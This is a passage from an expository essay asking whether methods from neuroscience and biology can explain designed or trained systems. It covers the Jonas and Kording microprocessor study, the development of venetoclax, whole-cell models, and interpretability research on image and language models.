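To compare transistors with neurons, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's change from off to on as the equivalent of a spike, the brief electrical pulse that neurons send. The resulting recordings looked surprisingly like those from neurons.

They then looked for tuning by plotting, for each transistor, the number of spikes in the previous 100 time steps against the brightness of the pixel the game had most recently displayed. They used Space Invaders because it covered the range of brightness most evenly. They sorted the curves by eye into simple ones with a single peak and more complex ones. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness.

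The paper shows five of these transistors, and none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The paper suggests that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game. If the chip runs one set of instructions while the screen is mostly dark and another while it is brighter, any transistor that is busier in one of those stages will seem to be tuned to brightness. Similarly, the cash register's tens wheel turned mostly when customers bought wine. A neuron, too, may seem tuned to a quantity because it calculates that quantity, or because it comes before or after the neurons that do.

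The authors also analyzed transistors as a group. They chose 64 that spiked at close to the average rate and recorded which were spiking at each moment during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Neuroscientists call such a pattern a "spike word". Most pairs of transistors had little or no correlation, which suggests treating them as independent. If they were independent, shuffling their labels should make no difference, but when the authors did this, the number spiking together changed a great deal.

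Weak correlations between pairs can add up. If each of n units spikes with probability p, and every pair has the same correlation r, then the variance of the number spiking at once is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The first part is the variance for independent units. Suppose r is 0.05, an invented value that looks negligible for any one pair. With 64 units, the part in square brackets is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15, so the variance is more than four times what it would be if the units were independent. Many units will spike together far more often than one would expect from looking at the pairs.

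Real neurons also combine weak correlations between pairs with strong overall coordination, and researchers often assume that this pattern reflects how the neurons interact. The transistors interact very simply, yet they produce remarkably similar statistics. If such different systems can produce the same pattern, finding it does little to help us tell which kind of system we are looking at.

### Rhythms and arrows

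Many neuroscience measurements are averages over many cells, because an electrode outside the cells or a brain scanner can't separate them. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging transistor switching within each of five areas of the chip, giving more weight to transistors near the centre of each area, and smoothing the result over time.

The averages resembled brain signals. Each area had its own rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law, as it does in the brain. Some neuroscientists take that pattern as a sign that the brain keeps itself at a critical point between order and disorder, but there is no good reason to believe that the 6502 does so. Others interpret a brain region's rhythms as clues to what it computes or how it communicates. On the chip, the rhythms are a by-product of the computation and reveal little about where information goes. The researchers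 had expected sharper peaks, so the result surprised them even though they knew how the chip works.

They then used these averages to work out which areas influence which others. *Granger causality* is a popular method for this, and it is really a test of prediction. To ask whether area X influences area Y, one compares two formulas for the current activity of Y:

yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + … + error

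yₜ = a₁yₜ₋₁ + a₂yₜ₋₂ + … + b₁xₜ₋₁ + b₂xₜ₋₂ + … + error

One model predicts Y from only Y's own past, and a second adds the past of X. If the second predicts noticeably better, X "Granger-causes" Y. The analysis used 20 steps of the past and a version of the method that also accounts for the other recorded areas.

The analysis got some of the arrows right. It found that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the special register that holds the results of arithmetic. But for Donkey Kong, it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall, it failed to detect the accumulator's obvious influence on the registers.

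This score is better than those of the other methods, and such a map might be a reasonable place to start. But a researcher who did not already know the chip could not have told the right arrows from the wrong ones. Even a perfect map would show only that the registers affect the accumulator, not that the chip is performing addition.

In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Kording blamed a social problem for how people use such maps. He said the statisticians who develop these methods know that the connections they find are statistical regularities, but every experimentalist he had talked to about the methods wanted to interpret the connections as causes. He said he too had once loved the idea, "maybe too much".

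### Six dimensions and 25 known signals

The last analysis was the only one to use the recordings of all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording applied a form of dimensionality reduction called non-negative matrix factorisation, which tries to describe the activity of every transistor as a mixture of a few shared signals. With six signals, the activity of transistor i at time t is approximately

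xᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t),

where the h's are the shared signals, the w's say how strongly this transistor follows each of them, and none of the numbers can be negative. The computer chooses the h's and w's to make the total squared error as small as possible. Over the 100,000 time steps that the authors analysed, this replaces 351 million numbers with about 621,000.

They then compared the six signals with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, which keeps the transistors in step. Another followed the read-write signal, which determines whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

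These findings about the chip are correct, and in a study of the brain they would probably count as a discovery. Neuroscientists often find that a signal of this kind tracks a variable they are interested in, such as an animal's position, and conclude that the variable matters to the brain. The 6502 does depend on its clock, but knowing that it has one explains almost nothing about how it processes information.

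*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* also relied on knowledge that would be missing for an unknown system. It used six dimensions, chosen by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results, and it shows the clearest of the 150 possible matches between those dimensions and 25 known signals. Having the list of signals meant already knowing part of how the processor works. Someone who had never heard of a read-write signal would have found a curve that went up and down and had to guess what it meant.

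### The authors' caveats and remedies

Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive. Converting a transistor's state into spikes may distort it, though they point out that spikes also simplify what neurons do. The chip was only starting up the games, so its activity covered a narrow range. The type of dimensionality reduction they used can't capture non-linear relationships, which transistors have. They also list many differences between brains and chips. For example, neurons are analogue and noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and came about through evolution.

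Jonas and Kording reply that several of the differences between the chip and a brain should have made the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It is small, it does the same thing every time, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it. They also mention similarities, such as modules that can switch their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that might act as clocks. So they see little reason to expect the methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

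This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the brain is harder, but it does not quite answer the objection that the methods suit brains better. For example, if parts of the brain are specialised for particular tasks, a lesion might reveal that specialisation, whereas the chip has none to reveal. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* accepts that tuning curves are arguably easier to justify in the brain because its areas are more strongly modular, but suggests that this modularity may be an illusion.

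One of their remedies is to design experiments that isolate a single computation. They say they would have learned more from lesions if they had controlled the exact code the processor was running, perhaps by having it repeat one mathematical operation. The adder example supports them. Suppose the experimenter runs all four sums of two binary digits instead of choosing one or two. If the carry is stuck at 0, only 1 + 1 fails, and if it is stuck at 1, every sum except 1 + 1 fails. The working gate must therefore output 1 for 1 + 1 and 0 for the other sums, so it is an AND gate. The experimenter can now work out exactly what the gate computes from the same lesions that suggested a "program A gate". But to choose the right tests, the experimenter had to know that the circuit adds binary digits.

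That kind of knowledge is what Jonas and Kording mean by better theory. If they had suspected that a processor contained adders, they could have looked for one. Jonas said in *PLOS Science Wednesday* that neuroscientists too often treat the formal description of what a behaviour computes, Marr's top level, as secondary. He wanted anyone studying whole neural systems to learn some computer science. He also wanted experiments that take hours instead of weeks, so that researchers could reject wrong hypotheses sooner. Kording complained that thousands of laboratories repeat basically the same measurement in slightly different settings before anyone understands what it means.

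They also asked for new methods of analysis, especially ones that search for hierarchies or compare several processors, and suggested that neuroscientists try such methods on a chip first. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* compares this to AI research, where people routinely try a new method on standard data sets or on artificial data with known properties. Some neuroscientists now do something similar when studying brain damage. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* compares four lesion methods on 91 artificial problems, each with one or two critical brain regions.

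### Criticisms of how they ran the experiment

*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (Science News, 2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop before publication, some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others told him he was attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper said openly what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", partly because a brain has no software separate from its hardware and rewires itself as it learns.

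The straw man charge is partly fair. As Fleming's undergraduate lesson suggests, few neuroscientists would claim that a single lesion or tuning curve explains a system. But a researcher who knows each method's weaknesses could still hope that they would cancel out with enough data of every kind. The experiment does more to undermine that hope, because Jonas and Kording had complete data of several kinds and the results did not fit together into an account of the processor.

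Jonas also reported in *PLOS Science Wednesday* that someone had told him the paper merely showed he was a bad experimentalist. He found it funny that many others agreed with his criticism of every method except the one they used themselves. The first complaint deserves to be taken seriously, because real investigators use one result to design the next experiment. Someone who found the clock, for instance, might have slowed it down to see which parts of the chip depended on it. Jonas and Kording applied each method more or less once, to the same three games. They also judged the results while knowing the right answer, and nobody gave the recordings to a neuroscientist who had never seen a processor to find out what they could learn in a year. The study therefore shows what these analyses produce when run on a large set of recordings, but it is weaker evidence about what a determined person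 could find out with the same tools.

Another criticism is that lesioning parts one at a time is not enough, even if the experimenter lesions every part. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, took the chip result as evidence for this and tested it on a tiny neural network that had evolved through mutation and selection to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person.

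Their single lesions gave contradictory results. Disabling one unit, node 0, and all 11 of its connections had hardly any effect. But cutting just one of those connections, a loop from node 0 to itself, did more harm than cutting any other connection in the network. Presumably node 0 still sends signals without its loop, but they are wrong and disrupt the other nodes more than no signals would.

Fakhar and Hilgetag instead disabled many different combinations of parts and calculated each part's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the network is assembled by adding its parts one at a time, a part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over all possible orders. For example, single lesions make the cash register's two parallel carry mechanisms look unimportant. If the register scores 100 when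 at least one of them works, whichever is added first raises the score by 100 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 50. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the values from 1,000 random orders, and node 0 ranked as the most important unit in the network.

This is an improvement for a system with redundant parts and a score that can go up and down, but it probably would not have rescued the experiment on the chip. Suppose that a game starts only if a certain m transistors are all working, and that the rest don't matter. Then the last of the m to join gets all the credit, and each is equally likely to be last, so each has a Shapley value of 1/m. Donkey Kong needs at least 1,560 transistors, so the method would list at least that many, each with less than a tenth of one percent of the credit. A finer measure than whether the first frame appears might separate them, but the method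 would still rank the transistors by how much they matter to Donkey Kong, and we want to know what they do.

Benster argues in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that the study left out the most promising kind of experiment, stimulating small groups of parts directly and observing the effects. Neuroscientists can already do this in young zebrafish. On the chip, an experimenter could vary the voltages on a single transistor and learn that it is a switch. They could then test a handful of transistors together to discover the logic gates, and then a small circuit such as an adder. By using the wiring diagram to see how these parts connect, they might arrive at the hierarchy an engineer would recognise.

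Testing every possible input is feasible, at least for small circuits. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so eight tests show everything it does. An eight-bit adder has 17 inputs, including the incoming carry, which makes 131,072 combinations. At 1,000 clock cycles a second and one test per cycle, the simulator would need a little over two minutes to test them all.

This seems to be the best criticism, since the simulator made such experiments possible and Jonas and Kording did not try them. They nearly conceded the point when they wrote that one might find an adder by controlling the inputs and outputs of one small region. But the experimenter has to know which 17 wires to control. On the chip, the wiring diagram narrows the search, and an engineer would recognise the repeated pattern of eight one-bit adders. In the brain, as Benster says, nobody knows what the modules are, or whether a hierarchy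 of modules is the right description.

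## Replies from biologists, and what biology achieved afterwards

Biologists can answer Lazebnik by arguing that making a useful change to a living thing takes less understanding than repairing a radio, or by pointing to something they have repaired.

### Hacking a smartphone

The plant biologist Kamoun (2017) takes the first approach in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* He replaces the radio with a smartphone because a phone keeps its instructions separate from its hardware, and he thinks an organism does the same with its genome. App developers need to know how to work with the phone's existing software, but not how its circuits work. Kamoun argues that biologists who edit genomes can likewise produce new functions with a fairly superficial understanding of the organism.

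Gene editing meets Lazebnik's standard of repair when somebody knows which part of the DNA is wrong. If a mutation in one gene causes a disease, an editor can correct it without knowing much about what the gene's protein does, just as Lazebnik's biologists could replace a burnt cylinder with a red one. But if the fault is spread over many genes that each contribute a little, the problem is like that of the mistuned radio, because biologists can change any letter of the DNA but don't know which ones to change.

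The comparison with apps is also a little generous. An app writer can ignore the phone's circuits because engineers who understood them wrote an operating system for other people to build on, and nobody did this for the genome. Michael (2025), in *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?*, welcomes Kamoun's idea and describes an impressive case in which researchers predictably changed the shape of a plant's root system. But they did it with designed genetic circuits, an approach others had developed in organisms such as yeast, so the result supports Lazebnik's faith in engineering at least as much as it supports hacking.

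Kamoun's other argument is about history. He imagines aliens who measure every signal in a smartphone and build perfect mathematical models of it, but still can't explain why the top row of keys begins with QWERTY. One of them makes progress by comparing many phones. She notices that some have AZERTY keyboards, that the layout varies with the user's language, and that old typewriters in an antique shop have the same layouts. Kamoun says that good biologists likewise study varied populations, whereas Lazebnik's biologists bought a pile of identical radios.

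A repairman doesn't need to know where QWERTY came from, but comparing varied radios could have helped with the mistuned one. Suppose the biologists had collected three working radios tuned to the same station, with these invented values:

| Coil (microhenries) | Capacitor (picofarads) | Coil × capacitor |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | 140 | 25,480 |
| 200 | 127 | 25,400 |
| 220 | 115 | 25,300 |

The parts' values differ by up to a fifth, but the product of those values hardly changes. Without learning any electronics, a biologist who noticed this would have found the rule that sets the frequency and could use it to retune the broken radio. But they would have to measure the parts first.

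### From a broken chromosome to a drug

To illustrate vague language, Lazebnik quoted a sentence about a "balance" between proteins of the BCL-2 family, which control whether a cell kills itself. Doctors now treat several blood cancers with venetoclax, a drug that blocks BCL-2 itself. Croce, Vaux and colleagues (2025) describe how this came about in *The BCL-2 protein family*. They took part in the work, so their account of its success is not independent, but it is detailed enough to show which methods mattered.

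Follicular lymphoma is a cancer of the white blood cells that make antibodies. In most cases, a piece of chromosome 18 has become attached to chromosome 14, next to an antibody gene. Croce's laboratory had already shown that a known cancer gene becomes very active when it is moved next to that antibody gene. So in the mid-1980s, the laboratory used the antibody gene to isolate the attached DNA from chromosome 18, and found the gene BCL-2.

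David Vaux learned what the gene BCL-2 does by adding more of it to cells, whereas Lazebnik's biologists only removed parts. Researchers expected BCL-2 to make cells multiply. Vaux put it into mouse cells that depend on a growth factor, then took the growth factor away. He was disappointed that the cells did not multiply, but then noticed that they looked healthy. He compared 18 lines of cells that had the added gene with 18 that did not. After four days without growth factor, all the lines without the added gene were dead, while almost all the lines with it still had many healthy cells, which began multiplying again when he restored the growth factor. BCL-2 had kept the cells from killing themselves.

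The idea for a drug came from the shape of a related protein, BCL-XL. In 1996 Stephen Fesik's team at Abbott Laboratories worked out its structure and saw a groove in its surface. They then showed that part of a death-promoting protein fits into the groove. Protective proteins such as BCL-2 keep a cell alive by holding death-promoting proteins in this way, so a small molecule that filled the groove might release the death-promoting proteins and kill a cancer cell.

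Abbott's chemical library contained nothing suitable, so Fesik's team found two small molecules that bind at neighbouring spots in the groove, linked them, and improved the result into a potent compound. It did not work as a pill. The next version did, but it also blocked BCL-XL, which keeps platelets alive, and patients' platelet counts fell. The team studied how a close relative of the drug sat in BCL-2 and used this to design venetoclax, which binds BCL-XL about a thousand times more weakly and spares platelets.

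The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved venetoclax on 11 April 2016, according to the agency's *Venetoclax (Venclexta) Tablets* (2016). The table adds later results from FDA (2020) and FDA (2026).

| Approval | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 106 with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia and a particular chromosome defect, after earlier treatment | None | 80% responded, 8% with complete remission |
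| 2020 | 431 with acute myeloid leukaemia, too old or ill for intensive chemotherapy | Azacitidine with venetoclax or placebo | Median survival 14.7 months against 9.6 |
| 2020 | 211 similar patients | Low-dose cytarabine with venetoclax or placebo | No significant gain in survival |
| 2026 | Untreated chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | Venetoclax plus acalabrutinib, against chemotherapy | 6% died against 14%, over about 41 months |

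The 2020 trial with azacitidine is the best evidence that venetoclax itself prolongs life, because the two groups differed only in whether they received it. In the 2026 trial, some of the benefit may have come from acalabrutinib. Still, venetoclax works, and biologists developed it without a circuit diagram of the cell.

### Was BCL-2 a burnt part?

Lazebnik could reply that he had allowed for this. Biologists found a visibly broken chromosome, identified the gene at the break, and gave the pharmaceutical industry a drug target.

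That does not seem to be the whole explanation, because venetoclax does not work especially well in follicular lymphoma, where the damage is. *Targeting the Bcl-2 Family in B Cell Lymphoma* reports that only 38% of follicular lymphoma patients responded to the drug alone. Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, with its 80% response rate, also involves too much BCL-2, but *Role of Non-Coding RNAs in the Development of Targeted Therapy and Immunotherapy* links the excess to the loss of two small regulatory RNA molecules, not to a break at BCL-2. The comparison is rough, because these figures come from different trials and higher doses may have helped in follicular lymphoma. But in a third cancer, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, only 18% of patients responded, and the amount of BCL-2 in their tumours did not clearly predict which patients would.

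*Targeted Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma* suggests that other mutations, or survival signals from the surrounding tissue, may make these tumours less dependent on BCL-2. A made-up example shows how a cell could have more BCL-2 and need it less. Venetoclax does not target MCL-1, another protective protein. Suppose one unit of either BCL-2 or MCL-1 can hold one unit of death-promoting protein.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
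|---|---|---|
| BCL-2 | 100 | 200 |
| MCL-1 | 0 | 100 |
| Death-promoting proteins | 90 | 90 |
| Death-promoting proteins left free when the drug blocks BCL-2 | 90 | 0 |

Cell A dies. Cell B has twice as much BCL-2 but survives because its MCL-1 can hold everything that the drug releases. A doctor who chose patients by their BCL-2 levels would pick the wrong one. Lazebnik disliked the sentence saying that a balance between two groups of proteins controls survival because it is true of both cells, and predicting which one the drug will kill requires quantities.

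BCL-2 looked like a burnt part when Croce's laboratory found it, but in many cancers it behaves more like one of several mistuned parts. Doctors have dealt with this largely by trying venetoclax and seeing who gets better. In multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, the drug works best in patients with a rearrangement that raises the activity of a different gene. According to *BH3 Mimetics in Hematologic Malignancies*, the reason is still largely unknown. *Targeting BCL-2 in Cancer* describes a large myeloma trial in which adding venetoclax controlled the cancer better, but more patients died, mostly of infections.

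Venetoclax also works without repairing cells, by causing cancer cells to destroy themselves. This helps patients because they can do without those cells, whereas destroying a broken radio would not help its owner.

Knockouts look more useful in the history of MCL-1 drugs than they did in the radio story. Mice that lost MCL-1 in their heart muscle died of heart failure. When several companies later tested drugs against MCL-1 with quite different structures, patients suffered heart damage. Croce and colleagues take this as a sign that blocking MCL-1 itself harms the heart. A knockout is a good guide here because a drug that blocks a protein does much the same thing. It would be less useful for predicting what happens when a protein's level rises by 10%.

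The researchers also didn't need to understand the full mechanism. Once free, the death-promoting proteins BAX and BAK make holes in the cell's mitochondria, the compartments that supply its energy. Croce and colleagues admit that biologists still fundamentally don't understand how they do this. Understanding one earlier step in great detail was enough, though it still took 30 years of work in many laboratories to reach the first approval, according to *Mitochondrial apoptosis and BH3 mimetics*.

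### Did biologists learn a formal language?

Lazebnik's prediction that formal methods would soon spread has partly come true. Biologists now exchange computer models mainly in the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML). An SBML file can list the substances in a model, their starting amounts, the reactions between them and a formula for the speed of each reaction, so that different programs can run the same model. The Systems Biology Graphical Notation (SBGN) gives the symbols in a diagram fixed meanings. A biologist usually needs both an SBGN drawing and a separate model to show the connections and quantities that an engineer puts in one circuit diagram.

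Biologists were already developing standard languages when Lazebnik called for one. The Gene Ontology project began in 1998, and the first version of SBML came out in 2001, so Michael probably gives Lazebnik's essay too much credit in saying that its call ultimately led to ontologies, which are controlled vocabularies for biological data. Ontologies let researchers compare genes across species and have helped them apply artificial intelligence to plant biology. But they only fix the meaning of words and don't describe quantities, which were half of what Lazebnik wanted.

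Progress towards one general language was slower. In *Zsyntax*, Boniolo, D'Agostino and Di Fiore (2010) proposed a notation that treats a biological process as a kind of logical deduction. Eight years after Lazebnik's essay, they still described it as a first step towards a comprehensive language for molecular biology.

Engineers' mathematics has done more where researchers applied it to a particular puzzle. Iglesias (2013), in *Systems Biology*, describes how this mathematics explained the swimming of the bacterium *E. coli*, which alternates between straight runs and random tumbles. When an attractive chemical appears, the bacterium tumbles less for a few seconds, then returns to its old rate although the chemical is still there. It does so even after mutations that greatly change the amounts of the proteins involved.

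Control engineers know a mechanism that behaves like this. Let z be the output, z* its normal level, and y a signal that pushes the output down. If

dy/dt = k(z − z*),

where k is a positive constant, then y keeps rising while z is too high and keeps falling while z is too low. The system can settle only when z = z*, however strong the stimulus is. Engineers call this integral control, and an analysis of the bacterium's equations found it there. It explains why the exact amounts of protein matter so little, which no list of essential parts would have shown.

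However, a different circuit can produce the same behaviour. In Iglesias's example, a stimulus raises X, X raises both Y and the output Z, and Y lowers Z. Under certain conditions, Z settles in proportion to X/Y, so if the stimulus doubles, X and Y both double and Z returns to its original level. The two circuits are mathematically related, but their wiring diagrams look quite different, and someone who saw only the perfect recovery could not tell which one a cell contained.

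### Brenner's objection to the remedy

*Sequences and consequences*, by the molecular biologist Brenner (2010), centers on this difficulty. Lazebnik had placed his hopes in systems biology, but Brenner thought the field had mostly produced more data. He mocked the results as "low input, high throughput, no output" biology, and objected to the hope that, with enough measurements, the right computer program would reveal how cells work.

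Working backwards from a system's behaviour to its mechanism is an *inverse problem*. Brenner's example is finding the structure of a molecule from the pattern it makes when it scatters X-rays. The detector records the strength of each spot but not its phase. If each phase has two possible values, n spots allow 2ⁿ combinations. Ten spots give 1,024, which a computer could try one by one, but 300 give about 10⁹⁰. Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by using other knowledge to propose a model. Checking a model is much easier than working backwards from the pattern, because it only requires calculating the pattern the model would make.

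The DREAM contests, in which teams receive data and try to work out the network that produced them, give some idea of how hard inverse problems are in biology. *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology* (Villaverde and Banga, 2014) quotes the organisers' finding that the vast majority of the teams' predictions were no better than random guesses. The organisers blamed a shortage of data and weak algorithms, while Brenner would have blamed the lack of a theory.

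Brenner went too far in calling the problem impossible. He says himself that it becomes solvable when researchers measure what was missing or add outside knowledge, and biologists can do both. For example, Iglesias describes researchers who identified which of several feedback loops matters most when yeast cells adjust to salty surroundings. They varied the salt stress in waves of different frequencies and compared normal cells with mutants. They succeeded because they could use control theory to work out which disturbances would be informative.

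Brenner's own proposal, Cellmap, was to work forwards from the parts. A mammalian cell has about 20,000 active genes, but their proteins work in groups. Groups averaging ten members would make about 2,000 molecular "devices", or about 200 in each of ten or so compartments. Biologists would work out what each device does to its inputs, and could then ignore its internal details and calculate what the connected devices do together. Brenner was happy to describe the devices with equations or electronic circuits, so although he rejected gathering data without a theory, he did not reject Lazebnik's wish for a formal description.

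Brenner disagreed more sharply with the view Kamoun later took. Both thought of the genome as information, but Brenner denied that a cell has any separate level of software "except one in our minds". The genome has an effect only through the molecules that read it. A biologist who doesn't understand those molecules can change a letter of DNA but can't predict what the change will do.

### Simulating a whole cell

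In 2012 Karr, Covert and colleagues published a forward model of an entire cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has only 525 genes. The model divided the cell's activity into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins, and gave each one its own mathematics. The processes ran separately for one simulated second at a time and then exchanged their results. Villaverde and Banga took recent work on whole-cell models as clear proof that such models were feasible.

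Karr and colleagues removed genes from the model one at a time and compared the results with experiments on the real bacterium. In 79% of cases, the model correctly predicted whether the bacterium needed the gene. Earlier experiments had classed 382 of the 482 protein-coding genes as essential, so guessing "essential" every time would have done about as well.

The model's mistakes were more useful. In 2013 Covert's group compared the model's predicted growth rates with those of real mutants. Some of the differences suggested that the model had the wrong speeds for particular enzymes, and laboratory measurements confirmed this. Lazebnik said biochemists used to make discoveries this way.

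The same group's larger 2020 model of *E. coli* exposed contradictions in decades of published data. When the model was given the reported output of the machinery that makes RNA and proteins, the simulated bacterium could not grow as fast as real ones. The model also correctly predicted new measurements of how long certain proteins last. Lazebnik had argued that a formal description would show biologists what to measure, and in these two bacteria it did. But bacteria have no BCL-2 proteins and far fewer genes than a human cell, so these models can't help a doctor decide whom to treat with venetoclax, and doctors still depend on clinical trials for that.

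## How interpretability researchers have answered

Interpretability researchers have taken several positions that bear on the two critiques, mostly without mentioning either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by a neuroscientist, is one of the few direct replies. It answers "no" to whether a biologist can understand a radio or a neuroscientist can understand a microprocessor, and "maybe" to whether a neuroscientist can understand a chatbot. According to a footnote, the chatbot might be the easiest of the three to understand, despite being the most complicated, because a language model is probably much more like a brain than a radio or processor is, so methods developed for brains may suit it better. The footnote gives no evidence for this objection, which Jonas and Kording left open.

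### Easier to study than brains

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) about how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. He listed the advantages of studying artificial networks and urged researchers to exploit them ruthlessly. He did not mention the chip, but we can check which of these advantages Jonas and Kording also had.

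| Olah's advantage | Did Jonas and Kording have it? |
|---|---|
| Recording every neuron on any number of inputs | Every transistor, but only three games |
| Knowing every connection and its strength | Yes |
| Many neurons are exact copies of one another | Partly, since the chip repeats small circuits such as the one-bit adder |
| Building an input from scratch to excite a chosen neuron | No |
| Disabling, forcing or editing any part | Yes |
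| Everyone can study the same system | Yes |

Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages and still did not get a satisfying explanation, so good access to a system is not enough to explain it. Olah's list is a reason to expect faster progress on networks than on brains, but a much weaker reason to expect that progress to end in an explanation.

Some of the listed advantages still hold in the comparison with the chip. Olah says it is not unusual to record every neuron in a network on millions of natural inputs, which are far more varied than ten seconds each of three games. An image network also applies the same detector all over the picture, so a researcher has to understand only one copy of it, though there would be 12,544 copies on a grid of 112 by 112 positions. Olah put the number of distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, a much-studied image network, at about 1,000,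 against about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. But the number of parts does not explain why Jonas and Kording failed, because their chip had only 3,510 transistors.

What they most clearly lacked was *feature visualisation*. The researcher picks a neuron and starts with an image of random noise, x. A computer calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activity, a, and then changes all the pixels a little in whichever direction raises it:

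new x = x + s × (slope of a at x),

where s is a small number. After many repetitions the image contains whatever excites the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect a whole head, or one ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. If the finished image shows eyes and ears in the right arrangement, Olah concludes that the neuron detects heads. If it shows only an eye, the neuron is probably responding mainly to eyes.

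The cash register's tens wheel turned mostly when customers bought wine. Someone who made up purchases from scratch to turn that wheel would find that high prices turned it, with or without wine. The same method might also have revealed what drove the transistors that seemed tuned to brightness. But a transistor that is simply on or off gives no slope to follow, so the experimenter would have to search by trial and error.

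Olah warns that the result also depends on the constraints researchers put on the image. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that such images can look compelling but have little to do with the network's computation. Even a reliable image is only a better tuning curve, because we would still have to find out what the rest of the network does with the neuron's response.

Olah looked to the weights for that, because he thought a patient researcher could read algorithms directly off them. He cited colleagues who had rewritten a large piece of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the model. This is close to Jonas and Kording's replacement standard, which they did not try to meet for any part of the chip. If Olah's colleagues wrote the new piece from their account of how the old one worked, it is also better evidence of understanding than a lookup table would be.

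The weights of language models are harder to read, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one reason. If a network represents more features than its activity has dimensions, the features' directions must overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions, A, B and C, are 120° apart. A component that reads B by measuring activity along B's direction will get cos 120° = −0.5 whenever A is fully on. This does no harm if the component turns negative numbers into zero and the network never needs A and B together. But a researcher reading the weights would see A inhibiting B and draw an arrow for it.

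Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights, meaning they are useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had already noticed that many connections between features in their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of words and word fragments, because the two features were never active together. In this respect a language model is harder to study than the 6502 chip, even though all the model's weights are visible, because every wire in the chip's diagram was a real wire.

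### A biology of trained systems

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* instead argues that researchers should study a language model as biologists study an organism. It compares training to evolution, a simple process that has produced very intricate organisms. People designed the training process, which is also fairly simple, but nobody designed the intricate mechanisms it produces. The paper likens its own tool, the attribution graph, to the microscope, which first let scientists see cells. An attribution graph is a diagram of a model's internal steps.

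This is an odd defence against Lazebnik, because he was complaining about biologists. It does give a reason to doubt his remedy, as Bird and Layzell's evolved circuits did. Engineers' methods might fail on a system because nobody designed it, but that doesn't show that biologists' methods will succeed. Biology's own record, including the development of venetoclax, is better evidence that they will.

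Olah made a related argument to neuroscientists in a 2026 keynote at the Cosyne conference. He asked for the talk not to go online, so the account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* relies on an attendee's notes. Critics had told Olah that building ever larger models was just engineering, not science. He replied that evolution was endless tinkering too, and that it had built our brains. He also rejected the idea that a system trained to predict text must be doing something shallow. The attendee illustrates this with a machine that people keep modifying to stay in the air longer. Better springs and parachutes help for a while, but eventually the only way to improve it further is to make it fly.

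Olah appealed to the audience to help Anthropic understand its models. He argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't work out the models, they probably can't work out the brain either. Jonas and Kording had said much the same about the processor. Both arguments give a reason to expect failure on the harder system if researchers fail on the easier one, but neither gives a reason to expect success on the easier one.

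The attendee agreed with Olah about this but thought he had misjudged his audience, because many of the scientists who had stayed in neuroscience wanted to understand animals and brains, whatever they thought of other intelligent systems. An openly hostile question got applause.

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the biological comparison to describe a more modest goal. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to use interpretability to do "model biology" on models that behave in worrying ways, and to find out whether we should be concerned. A doctor can often answer that sort of question about a patient without fully understanding how the body works.

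### Better rules for drawing conclusions

Hu and colleagues also draw on neuroscience, but mostly as a warning. Early researchers found neurons that responded to faces and hoped these would explain how the brain represents objects. Researchers took decades to separate the questions that this hope had conflated. Those who study image networks then went through the same stages, first finding single units that seemed to detect objects and later learning that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

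Hu and colleagues do not cite Lazebnik or Jonas and Kording. Still, the rules they propose cover most of the mistakes in the chip experiment. They want researchers to

- ask how much a result depends on the way they measured it;
- treat the choice of part, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis;
- separate information that a system represents from information that it uses;
- separate the finding that a part has an effect from a claim about its role;
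- work out how the roles depend on one another;
- look for what stays the same when conditions or components change, and then reconsider the choice of part.

Some transistors seemed tuned to the brightness of the screen in Space Invaders. Their tuning curves show that an observer could guess something about the brightness from their switching. To learn whether the chip uses that information, the experimenter should change it and see whether later steps change as expected.

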